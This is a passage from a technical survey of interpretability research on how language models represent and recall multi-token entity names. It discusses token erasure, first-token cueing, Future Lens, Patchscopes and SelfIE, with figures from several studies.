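3. Remove any token that two roles in the same item share. If the target were San Diego and the control San Juan, " San" would go from both.
4. At each layer, find the best rank among a name's remaining tokens and count a hit if it is within the top 100.
5. Subtract the control's hits from the target's, and average over a band of layers.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the band is layers 23 to 30. If Spain was a hit at six of these eight layers and the control at one, the item's score would be 6/8 − 1/8, or 0.625. The researchers chose the band using a separate set of facts that shared no intermediate entities with the test set, and recorded the choice before they ran the tests. They also excluded the model's last layer.

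When the models had given in to three agents, the average J-lens score was 0.85 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 and 0.24 in two other models, and 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B. All four scores are above the control, but they depend heavily on the threshold. With the top 10 instead of the top 100, the score was 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 in the rest. The researchers had planned to use the top 10 but switched to the top 100 before testing, after the stricter threshold selected no layers.

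They also checked for copying, which is a concern for the wrong answer because the other agents push it. When models adopted the wrong answer, the scores for the entity behind it (Italy in this example) were 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the three models other than Llama. When one agent only mentioned the wrong answer and the model kept its original answer, the scores were 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. Mentioning the entity by name raised them to only 0.18, 0.06 and 0.01. Copying words from the conversation therefore explains little of the result.

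Association is harder to rule out. In several categories, 96 to 98 per cent of the answers fit more than one intermediate entity, so the answer alone doesn't identify the one the study looks for. *Silent Dissent* therefore does not claim that the models infer the step behind the other agents' answer. The control doesn't rule out association for the original entity either, because an unrelated country has no special connection with the Sagrada Familia. A score above the control could come from either a loose link between the building and Spain or recall of the building's location.

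The matching rule is still a first-token rule. If only the target has " San", the token is kept, and San Francisco could still be counted as San Diego. The rule can also remove too much. In one category, which links a person to a university and then to its city, 23 per cent of the universities share all their content words with the answer, so the study has to leave them out.

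## Names in the question that span several tokens

The subject of a question can also take several tokens, and a left-to-right model can't identify it from the first one alone. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so in a text that begins "The Space", the state over " Space" is the same whether the next word is "Needle", "Station" or "Jam". The model can connect the name with Seattle only after it has processed "Needle", so information about the building gathers at the name's last token. That is also where Meng and colleagues found the middle-layer states that helped to recover "Seattle".

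*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives this explanation but doesn't treat it as a strict rule. For example, a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff", before it reads "el" and "Tower".

### How a word comes together at its last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the state at a word's last token reflects the whole word. They took 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier labelled each state as word or nonword according to the four most similar states in its training data. Its accuracy peaked at 89 per cent at the last token, in layer 13, but reached only 61 per cent at the second-to-last token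 of longer words, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The state at the second-to-last token cannot draw on the final piece, and many beginnings can still turn into either a word or a nonword.

In another test, Kaplan and colleagues split words that the vocabulary stores whole, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the hidden state at "ts" with the model's input embeddings, because the output matrix would have pointed to the next token instead of the current word. Around layer 15, the closest embedding belonged to the original word in more than 80 per cent of cases. When a typo had caused the split, the figure was about 40 per cent. They also got the model to write out many words that naturally span several tokens, using only the last token's state.

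In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used patching to find which parts of the model combine the pieces of a split word. Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece of a split word and the state for the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". The second piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from what attention brings in from the first. Across such pairs, they copied the attention output of Llama-2-7B's second layer from the successful run into the failed one. This closed 53 per cent of the gap, moving the state over "or" in "error", for example, towards the one for "poor".

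For other pairs, which shared the first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od", the attention patch closed only 1 per cent of the gap. Patching the output of the same layer's MLP, the component that transforms each position separately, closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two pieces. Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all 12 models they tested.

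Words split into more tokens need more layers. Llama-2-7B had closed 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words, counting layers from zero. Models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10 layers. A study that read every subject at one very early layer would therefore compare short names that the model had finished putting together with long ones that it had not.

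Sometimes the model doesn't combine the pieces of a split word. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. But when the split was "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter used only words that exist as single tokens, because their method needs an intact version for comparison. They leave open whether names and rare words, which have no such version, go through the same process. Their results apply even less directly to names made of ordinary words, such as "Space Needle". The attention patch closed 51 per cent of the gap for split words but 6 per cent, on the same measure, for phrases like "the cat" and "a cat", which need no assembly. Nobody has shown whether "Space Needle" is more like a split word or one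 of these phrases.

### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues did not find " Star" in the state over " Wars", though they had expected to if that state represents *Star Wars*.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are classifiers that multiply a hidden state by a learned matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. At each layer, separate probes predicted the current token, the next token, and the tokens one, two and three places back. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of varied text, then tested them on CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7B and 5,495 for Llama-3-8B.

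At the last token of a subject, the probes for the current and earlier tokens lost much of their accuracy in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues place the loss around layer 10 in a summary of the work. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a subject and at tokens outside it. The last tokens of multi-token words in Wikipedia behaved like the last tokens of names. When the subject was a single token, the probes recovered the token before it in nearly 100 per cent of cases. The loss therefore seems to depend on several tokens forming one unit, not on the word's role as the subject. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it builds a representation of the whole.

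They turned this pattern into a method for finding the units a model uses, which they call its implicit vocabulary. Let δ(t, i) be the probability that the probe gives to the correct token at position t+i when it reads the state at position t in layer 1, minus the same probability in layer 9. A large δ means that the token has become much harder to recover. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the erasure score is

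ψ = [ δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n), summed over t = p, …, q and i = −2, −1

The sign is plus if the token at t+i lies inside the sequence and minus if the token comes before the sequence. In an example with invented numbers, "Calgary" is split into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The state over "g" loses 0.2 of the probability for "Cal", and the state over "ary" loses 0.7 for "Cal", 0.8 for "g" and 0.7 for "ary" itself. No token before the word becomes harder to recover. The whole word scores 2.4/7, or 0.34. The fragment "g" plus "ary" scores only 0.6/5, or 0.12, because the two losses for "Cal" are now subtracted.

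An algorithm scores every possible sequence in a document and keeps the highest-scoring ones that don't overlap. It recovered about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7B, and 44.9 per cent of them were multi-token words or names. The top 50 included "North Dakota", "Kuwait" and "Mediterranean", but also "enn State", a fragment of "Penn State". The algorithm found only about 1.6 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B it recovered about 900 sequences, of which only 5 per cent were multi-token words or names, although others were plausible phrases such as "gold medalists". Erasure is thus a clear effect on average, but a poor way to decide whether a model treats a particular name as a unit. The evidence is also limited to two Llama models, English text and entities the models know.

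"Erasure" may also be too strong a word. A failed probe shows that a linear map trained on general text can't recover the token, but the information could survive in another form. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) transformed last-token states from Llama-2-7B with the weights of attention heads that copy text literally. Arithmetic on word forms, in which "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" should land closest to "dancing", worked better on the transformed states than on the untransformed ones. The last-token states therefore still contain some information about a word's written form. The experiment didn't test whether " Star" can be recovered from the state over " Wars", so it qualifies the earlier result without contradicting it.

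A name's own tokens are therefore a poor test, in a layer-by-layer readout, of whether the model has identified the entity. If " Star" ranks low in the readout at " Wars", the model may still have identified the film series.

### Reading the wrong position

Other parts of the model also read a name from its last token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) repeated passages of random tokens that contained a name and looked for attention heads that help to copy it. Some heads raised the probability of the name's second token before the model had written the first, so they seemed to carry information about more than the next token. These heads tended to attend to the last token of the name's earlier occurrence. Across heads in Llama-2-7B, the correlation between raising the second token's probability and attending to the last token was 0.44. The heads that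 copied one token at a time attended to the token they were about to copy.

Reading a few tokens after the name usually doesn't help. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studies how models repeat a name from the text. It reports that when the position that produces the output could no longer attend to the name, the surrounding words generally did not contain the entity. An added description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", could supply the entity, but only if the description was correct. A probe on the words after a name may therefore find the entity for only some subjects.

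The last token of a dataset's annotated subject can also be the wrong token to read. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a text in which the annotators had marked "World Serpent" as the subject. The model instead attended to "Jörmungandr", another name for the same creature that also appears in the text, and it didn't seem to concentrate on that name's last token either. In another example, the annotated subject was "Bob Bourne", but the model attended to "Bob Bourne's father". Reading the last token of "Bourne" would give information about the son rather than his father.

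### Mistaken identity

A readout taken at the right position can still reflect the wrong entity. Rohweder and colleagues found such cases with their "known for" version of the J-lens, which reads the hidden state at the end of a subject's name. For Rolf Thommessen, whom their dataset lists as an actor, the lens ranked "whistlebl" first. They trace this to Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

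Rohweder and colleagues call this reference competition and say that the last few tokens of a name "seem to dominate". The state over "Thommessen" can draw on "Rolf", but the first name apparently has too little influence. The result resembles "advance" plus "d", where the last piece kept a meaning of its own. However, the claim about last tokens rests on a few examples, and Rohweder and colleagues don't count how often a surname overrides a first name.

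It is also unclear whether the model or the lens makes the mistake. Some of their other figures suggest that the lens is part of the problem. The model wrote two short continuations about each of 361 stars and mentioned the right constellation for 48 per cent of them, but the lens had the constellation in its top five for only 6 per cent. For at least 42 per cent of the stars, then, the model named the constellation but it was missing from the lens's top five. The lens may have read some of these stars as something else, and for others it may have ranked different facts about the star higher. Asking the model who Rolf Thommessen is would help to show whether the model mistakes him for someone else or the lens misreads the model.

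Recall scores can be misleading when a model identifies the wrong subject. Suppose a researcher asks for Thommessen's occupation and looks for " actor" at each layer. If the model has retrieved facts about the law firm instead, " actor" will rank low and the result will look like failed or late recall, even though retrieval worked. A study can also miss a misidentification, since a model that confuses two Norwegians would still get the native language right. Rohweder and colleagues therefore recommend checking which entity a model associates with each name, recording ambiguous names, and counting errors of identification separately from errors in reading out the relation. A researcher would have to do this for each model, since models can resolve the same name differently.

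### Unusual splits of the same text

A researcher can feed the model a prompt split into different tokens than the tokenizer would choose, without changing any characters. Many such splits are usually possible. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) draws them at random from a graph in which each edge is a token and each complete path is one way to split the text. As its title says, the effect on models differs between languages.

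Unusual splits often leave factual recall intact, but how often depends heavily on the model. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) measured accuracy on several benchmarks with the usual split, random splits and text divided into single characters. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on WikidataQA, a set of short-answer factual questions.

| Model | Usual split | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
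| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6 | 66.2 | 60.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.2 | 44.4 | 41.0 |

*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's hidden states predict which splits will work. The paper mainly studies whether facts that developers have edited or removed stay hidden under other splits, but this test used unmodified models. It covered five models and six datasets, with 30 random splits of each prompt, and included only facts the model gets right with the usual split. A split converges if the correct answer appears anywhere in the text the model then generates.

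For each split, Baser and colleagues took the hidden state at the subject's last token, a third of the way through the network, and computed its cosine similarity to the state from the usual split. They measured how well this similarity predicts convergence by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen split that converges has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen split that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC ranged from 0.684 to 0.850 across models and datasets. The number of tokens that differ between the two splits was a worse predictor in every case, with AUCs from 0.526 to 0.674.

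The result fits the idea that recall depends on assembling the right state at the end of the name. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Baser and colleagues re-split the whole prompt. In their illustration, "The phone number of John Doe is" contains the pieces "phon", "e nu" and "mber", so the model might fail because it misread the relation rather than the name. The similarity could then be low simply because the whole prompt is badly broken up. An AUC also doesn't measure how often unusual splits succeed. CounterFact had some of the lowest AUCs, between 0.684 and 0.723.

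The test is even less informative about layer-by-layer readouts because it scores only the generated text. A split can converge even if the answer reaches the top ranks several layers later than usual, or if a lens at the subject's last token returns something quite different. To measure these differences, a researcher would have to re-split only the subject and compare the readings with those from the original split, both at the subject's last token and at the end of the prompt.

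Tokenizers often break names in non-Latin scripts into many pieces. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) found that names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, took an average of 16.5 tokens in a Qwen model and 9.3 in a Gemma model. Longer names were harder to match with their Latin forms from the hidden state at layer 8. But the extra splitting of a name's Devanagari form, relative to its Latin form, hardly predicted the difference in the model's performance between the two (rank correlations of 0.02 and 0.06). Automatic transliteration into Latin letters reduced the number of tokens but lowered performance in most cases, whereas the Latin spelling that people actually use improved it. Two of the paper's analyses partly favour the tokenizer as an explanation, but the transliteration result suggests that a model's familiarity with a written form matters more than the number of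 tokens.

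## How far the first token settles the rest

Scoring only the first token is reasonable if the rest of an answer nearly always follows from that token. Researchers can test this by giving a model the correct first token and letting it write the rest. In one 2026 study, models finished the phrase about nine times in ten. In another from the same year, they corrected fewer than half of the answers they had got wrong.

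The high figure comes from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, which gave five models 2,400 prompts that describe a concept without naming it. For a prompt about an object with gravity strong enough to trap light, for example, the concept is "black hole". The researchers supplied the first token, "black", and counted a success only if the model wrote exactly the remaining tokens. The models succeeded in 89.9 per cent of cases. (The paper needs this result for Concept Lens, a method that builds candidate phrases from single tokens.)

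The test is easier than it sounds, because most of the phrases are short. Depending on the tokenizer, 72 to 81 per cent of the concepts have two tokens, which leaves the model one token to write, and only 4 to 7 per cent have four. The average is therefore weak evidence about long names. The prompts also make the test easier, because GPT-5.5 wrote the descriptions under instructions to identify the concept in ordinary usage, so the model mostly has to recognise a description. Even without being given a first token, the models included the right concept in their lists of up to 25 candidates for 43 to 71 per cent of the prompts.

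### Correcting wrong answers with one token

The other study is *On the Tip of the Tongue*, by Sok, Yeom and colleagues (October 2026), which has the same main title as the paper on editing the model's output step. Its method, First-Token Cueing, changes only the text. It is modeled on experiments in which people who can't produce a word they know often find it after hearing its first sound.

Sok and colleagues tested 16 chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The models answered English questions without documents to consult. The questions came from TriviaQA and from NQ-Open and WebQuestions, which draw on Google queries.

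Each model first answered every question from a prompt containing five worked examples. Sok and colleagues then gave it the same prompt again, without its earlier answer, and started its reply with the first token of the reference answer. In both runs the model always chose its most probable next token, and another language model graded the result. (The grader agreed with an author's labels on 93 per cent of 200 replies, and 13 of the 14 disagreements were correct replies that it rejected.) The main results leave out one-token answers, since the first token would be the whole answer. The table below shows six of the models.

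| Model | Wrong without the cue | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3,856 of 11,593 | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5,936 of 12,253 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,628 of 12,253 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

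One token corrected between 21.6 and 48.6 per cent of each model's wrong answers, and between 40 and 50 per cent in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected was about the same.

The answers that stayed wrong matter more for first-token scoring. Given the correct first token as a cue, Llama-3.1-8B got 89.2 per cent of the TriviaQA questions right, but 59.0 per cent in NQ-Open and 58.2 per cent in WebQuestions. Some of the remaining errors have causes other than failing to find the rest of the name, since the largest model of each family still failed on 15 to 19 per cent of its original errors even with the whole reference answer in place. Sometimes the model doesn't stop in time, as when Llama-3.1-8B extends "Colorado" to "Colorado River".

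The cue helped less with longer answers. Across all questions, it raised accuracy by 12 to 70 percentage points for one-token answers, depending on the model, and by 2 to 12 points for answers of five tokens or more. It also helped less in languages where the first token is often a single character. On translated versions of the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B gained 23.8 points in English and 15.7 in Russian.

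### When the model ranks the right token first

A layer-by-layer study checks whether the model ranks the correct first token highly without being given it, so we also need to know how often a model ranks that token highly and still answers wrongly. Sok and colleagues report where the correct first token ranked at the model's output when the answer was wrong, averaged over the 16 models.

| Rank of the correct first token | Corrected with the cue | Share of wrong answers |
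|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2–5 | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6–50 | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51–1,000 | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Over 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.6% |

In 7.4 per cent of the wrong answers, the correct first token ranked first, so first-token scoring would count them as recalled. This distorts results more for less accurate models. If the 7.4 per cent average held for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3 270M, about 340 of Llama's wrong answers would count as recalled, alongside at most 7,625 correct ones. For Gemma, about 800 wrong answers would count, alongside at most 718 correct ones, so a first-token match would be more likely to be wrong than right.

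Looser thresholds are much less reliable. The correct first token was in the top 5 for 29 per cent of the wrong answers and in the top 50 for 59 per cent, so a hit at these ranks is poor evidence that the model will give the right answer. The model may still be able to complete the answer once it has the first token. When the researchers supplied a correct first token that had ranked second to fifth, the models got about two-thirds of the answers right.

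### Where errors begin

Since so few wrong answers start with the right token, most errors must already be present at the first token. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, is also evidence for this. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, entropy was highest at the first token, and first-token entropy predicted whether the answer was right nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer. Entropy at the second and third tokens was much less informative. Across the 16 models, first-token entropy predicted correctness with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.83.

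Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found a similar pattern in longer texts. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked false or unsupported passages in responses that models wrote from source documents. In four models, entropy distinguished the first token of such a passage from ordinary tokens with an AUC close to 0.8, but for later tokens the AUC was only slightly above 0.5. A model that has begun a false name can often finish it with little uncertainty, so its confidence in the later tokens doesn't reveal the error.

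This is weaker evidence about recall, because the models had documents to work from. The result also varied greatly between responses. Many of the ordinary tokens in the comparison don't begin a name or a number. The first token of a name is often hard to predict even when the name is right, so part of the 0.8 may come from the kinds of words that begin false passages. Sok and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the first tokens of correct answers with those of wrong ones.

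### The information in a first token

A correct first token starts the answer, but it also rules out other answers. Suppose the 69 universities in the LRE dataset are equally likely. One bit of information halves the number of options, so identifying one university takes log₂ 69, or 6.1 bits. "University" leaves 29 names and therefore supplies

log₂(69 / 29) ≈ 1.25 bits

A first token that begins only one name on the list supplies all 6.1.

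A high correction rate alone can't establish recall, because a guesser who knows the list of 69 universities but nothing about the person can often get the answer from its first token. Without a cue, the guesser is right 1.4 per cent of the time. This rises only to 3.4 per cent after "University", but to 100 per cent after a unique first token. Averaged over all 69 universities, the success rate equals the number of different first tokens divided by the number of names. Based on the collapse rate, the list has about 40 different first tokens, so the guesser would be right 58 per cent of the time, which is higher than the correction rate of any model in the cueing study. The two figures come from different tasks, however, and an open question has far more than 69 possible answers.

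### Recall or elimination

Sok and colleagues acknowledge that the first token can give away the answer. For example, anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. They therefore tested other openings. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average. In two Llama models, the most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed almost nothing. The benefit therefore depends on which token the model receives. But these controls can't show whether the correct token helps the model recall the answer or rule out alternatives, because a wrong first token would also mislead a model that was guessing.

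Sok and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect first tokens that carry about the same information. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places, and tested each question with the first token of its own correct answer and with that of its partner's. They used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's likely choices. The main comparison covers cases where the model gave the two tokens probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. A model that merely eliminated options should continue both starts with equal confidence. All four models in this test were more confident after the correct start in 60 to 67 per cent of questions, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

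This is good evidence that the models contain information about the answer beyond the first token, though the effect is modest. If a model always preferred the correct start when it had this information, and otherwise chose between the two starts at random, these figures would mean it had the information in 20 to 33 per cent of questions. The information may also be less specific than the fact. Asked for a Russian novelist, a model might continue "Fy" more confidently than "Br" because the name sounds Russian. Matching the probabilities removes some of this advantage. In Llama-3.1-8B the preference also remained with narrower categories, such as city or country, but these would not separate Russian novelists from American ones.

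The overlap between the errors corrected by supplying the first token and those corrected by written reasoning gives a second kind of evidence. Sok and colleagues had two Llama models reason before answering, 16 times for each question, without supplying the first token. At least one attempt was right for 59 per cent of the 8B model's original errors and 47 per cent of the 70B model's. When given the first token, both models corrected about 60 per cent of the errors that reasoning could solve, compared with 27 per cent of the remaining errors for the 8B model and 34 per cent for the 70B model. Reasoning could also solve 77 per cent of the errors that the first token corrected in the 8B model and 62 per cent of those it corrected in the 70B model.

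Sok and colleagues take success in any of the 16 attempts as a sign that the model has stored the fact. But a model that guesses correctly 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Questions with few plausible answers are easier to get right both by repeated guessing and by elimination, so some overlap would occur even without recall.

They also asked whether the cue helps most when its token begins only one answer in the dataset. As a baseline, they completed every first token that was likely under the model and counted a question as solved if any completion was right. They then looked at questions where the correct first token was not among those. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cue beat the baseline by 8 points for unique first tokens, by about 15 points for tokens shared by 2 to 20 answers, and by less than 1 point for tokens shared by more. Sok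 and colleagues consider the 15-point gain more consistent with recall. However, they counted answers to all questions in a dataset, and a token that begins ten of those answers might begin only one city. The gain of less than 1 point suggests that the cue may help little with names such as "University of Chicago", which start with a common token.

A more direct control would give the model the same cue without naming the subject. A researcher could ask "Which university did this person attend?", supply the first token of Ana Ruiz's university, and count how often the model completes the right name. Subtracting this rate from the rate with her name in the question would show how much the model's information about Ruiz contributes. Neither study ran this control, so the 89.9 per cent and the correction rates both include an unknown amount of elimination.

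Sok and colleagues describe their method as a behavioural test and don't read the models' internal states. This matters for layer-by-layer studies because, as with teacher forcing, the model may not retrieve the fact until it processes the supplied token.

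## Generating several tokens from one hidden state

Supplying the first token shows that a model can finish a name, but not whether a hidden state contained the whole name before that token was supplied. Several methods try to recover the whole name from that one state. Some train a map from the state to later tokens. Others copy the state into a second run of the model and let it generate text, which can produce names of any length. However, a model can also finish many names from what it learned in training, without using the state.

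### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, knew of no earlier work on reading distant tokens from a single hidden state. In one of their examples, the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at " in" produces " New", and they asked whether it also predicts " York" and " City". They write N for a token's distance from the next token, so " New" is N = 0, " York" is N = 1 and " City" is N = 2.

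Their simplest methods are linear. For each layer and each distance up to N = 3, they trained one map from the 4,096 numbers of the hidden state straight to a score for each token in the vocabulary. A second map estimates a later final-layer state:

h_(T+N), at the last layer ≈ f(h_T, at layer l)

The model's own output matrix then turns the estimate into a ranking. This works like a tuned lens that estimates the final-layer state in a later column of the grid. To predict " York", f takes the state at " in" and should return the final-layer state at " New". Neither map takes the token " New" as input.

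Another method, used by Pal and colleagues, transplants the state into a different prompt. They ran the model on a generic prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaced the layer-l state at its last position with the one from " in", and let the model continue. If it writes "New", the information must have come from the transplanted state, because the generic prompt has nothing to do with Madison Square Garden.

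A state may contain the information even if a generic prompt fails to bring it out, so the last method trains the prompt. The learned prompt consists of ten vectors instead of words, with a separate set for each layer. Training adjusts only these vectors, to bring the model's prediction after the transplant close to its prediction in the original text. Training for N = 1 worked best and carried over well to other distances.

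The test used 1,000 positions from the Pile, a large text collection on which GPT-J was trained, where the model had predicted the next token correctly. The learned prompt did best at layer 14, in the middle of the network, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method found the N = 1 token at layer 14, by the length of the last token in the text.

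| Method | Under 4 characters | 4 characters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, to the vocabulary | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| Linear, to a later state | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Fixed prompt | 21.8 | 18.0 |
| Learned prompt | 46.9 | 52.1 |

The averages, weighted by how common the two groups are, are about 25 per cent for both linear methods, 20 per cent for the fixed prompt and 49 per cent for the learned prompt. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent token pairs reached 20.1 per cent, about the same as the fixed prompt and less than half the learned prompt's score.

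Multi-token named entities were no easier to predict than other text. The learned prompt correctly predicted 44 per cent of their tokens at N = 1, 42 per cent at N = 2 and 37 per cent at N = 3. Pal and colleagues conclude that information about later tokens is broadly present, not only where the model is about to write a long name.

The two prompt methods use teacher forcing. In their formulas, the original tokens follow the prompt, so the text already contains " New" when the model predicts " York". The linear maps aren't given these earlier tokens. The gap between 49 and 25 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much more information the learned prompt extracts from the hidden state. Similarly, 37 per cent at N = 3 doesn't mean that the method generated 37 per cent of the four-token names correctly without being given the earlier tokens.

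The supplied token doesn't explain the whole result either, since the fixed prompt received it too and reached only 20 per cent. But training may have made the learned prompt better at getting the model to continue ordinary text, whatever state the model receives. Running the learned prompt with a state from an unrelated text would show how much of the 49 per cent depends on the right state.

Accuracy at N = 1 was 26 per cent when the model gave its next token a probability below 0.3, and 95 per cent when the probability was above 0.9. Pal and colleagues suggest trusting the method when the model is confident. Those may also be the cases where the first token determines the rest, as in a famous title or a standard licence notice.

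For the text "Marty McFly from", the readings at " from" change from place names such as "Australia" and "Boston" to "Back to the Future". At the end of "Marty", before the model has read the surname, some middle layers give "McDonough". This is a sensible guess at what comes next, and it shows that the method measures the text the model expects, which may differ from the entity the text is about.

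### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, turned the transplant into a general method. A source prompt provides the hidden state, and a target prompt determines what kind of information the model should write about it. To find out whether a state identifies the largest city of the United States, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on a text that mentions the United States and save the state over " States" at some layer.
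2. Run the model on the target prompt "The largest city in x" up to a chosen layer, which need not be the same one.
3. Replace the state at "x" with the saved state.
4. Let the model finish the run and write up to 20 tokens, then look for "New York City".

The second run can use a different model. The logit lens and Future Lens's transplant are special cases of this method. In the logit lens, the state goes directly to the last layer, and in Future Lens's transplant, it goes into the same layer it came from.

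Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with classifiers trained on the same hidden states, using 12 relations in GPT-J. Patchscopes did significantly better on six. It found the chief executive of a company in 47.8 per cent of cases, against 5.0 per cent for the classifier, and a food from a country in 63.8 per cent, against 5.1 per cent. The results were almost equal for the constellation of a star, at 18.4 per cent for Patchscopes and 17.5 per cent for the classifier.

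The classifiers had little training data, since half of the relations had fewer than 40 facts. The scoring also favoured Patchscopes. An answer counted if it appeared in the generated text for any target layer, so each state had 28 chances to produce it, with up to 20 tokens each time. As with a search for first tokens over many layers, counting how often wrong answers from the same relation appear would show how many matches come from the number of attempts.

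Even a genuine match doesn't mean that the state contained the answer. The target prompt supplies the words "The largest city in", and the model still has layers to run after the insertion. If the state identifies only the United States, the model can retrieve New York City during the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can add information, so the state need not store everything in the output. Their method guarantees only that nothing else from the source text enters the second run.

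The same problem affects their most vivid example. They gave the 13-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna a target prompt of names with short descriptions, and inserted the hidden state from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With the state from layer 1 or 2, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". With the state from layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with the state from layer 6, it named Diana and described her dates, marriage and humanitarian work.

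This is good evidence that the state includes more of the name at later layers, because the early descriptions fit only the end of the name. It is much weaker evidence that the state at layer 6 contained the years 1961 and 1997, because the model can add the dates from its own knowledge once it has written Diana's name.

In another experiment, they took states from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and had either that model or the 13-billion-parameter version write the descriptions. The larger model's descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's. The states came from the smaller model in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the model that wrote the descriptions.

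The method can also cause a bad description. The descriptions' similarity to Wikipedia rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the placeholder "x" caused the decline. If the saved state is inserted at layer 8, the earlier layers still hold the state for "x" at that position, and every token the model generates afterwards can attend to it in those layers. The decline therefore doesn't show that the model lost information about the entity.

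### SelfIE and the contribution of each token

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, at the same time. They inserted the hidden state at five placeholder positions in the third layer of Llama-2-70B-Chat, whichever layer the state came from, and started the model's reply with a promise to summarise the message. Inserting the state this early leaves nearly all the model's layers to interpret it. Accuracy was generally higher when they inserted it before layer 20.

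They tested the method on descriptions of a text-based game, where the model had to choose which of two conditions applied to an object. It chose correctly in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, about as often as a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. Smaller models did worse, largely because they ignored the instruction to choose more often. The 7-billion-parameter model gave neither condition in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the largest model. When the models did choose, their accuracy was similar across sizes, so a wrong reading may mean only that the model failed to follow the target prompt.

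Chen and colleagues also noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has described the state. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the state may have contained the whole statement or only the mountain. They therefore score every token by how much the state raises its probability:

score(t_i) = P(t_i | prompt, t_1, …, t_(i−1), state) − P(t_i | prompt, t_1, …, t_(i−1))

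Both runs contain the tokens written so far. The following numbers are invented.

| Token | With the state | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Mount" | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| " Everest" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| " is" | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| " popular" | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The name depends on the hidden state, but the tokens after it can be predicted from the name. This kind of comparison suits multi-token answers because it separates what the hidden state adds from what can already be predicted from the earlier tokens.

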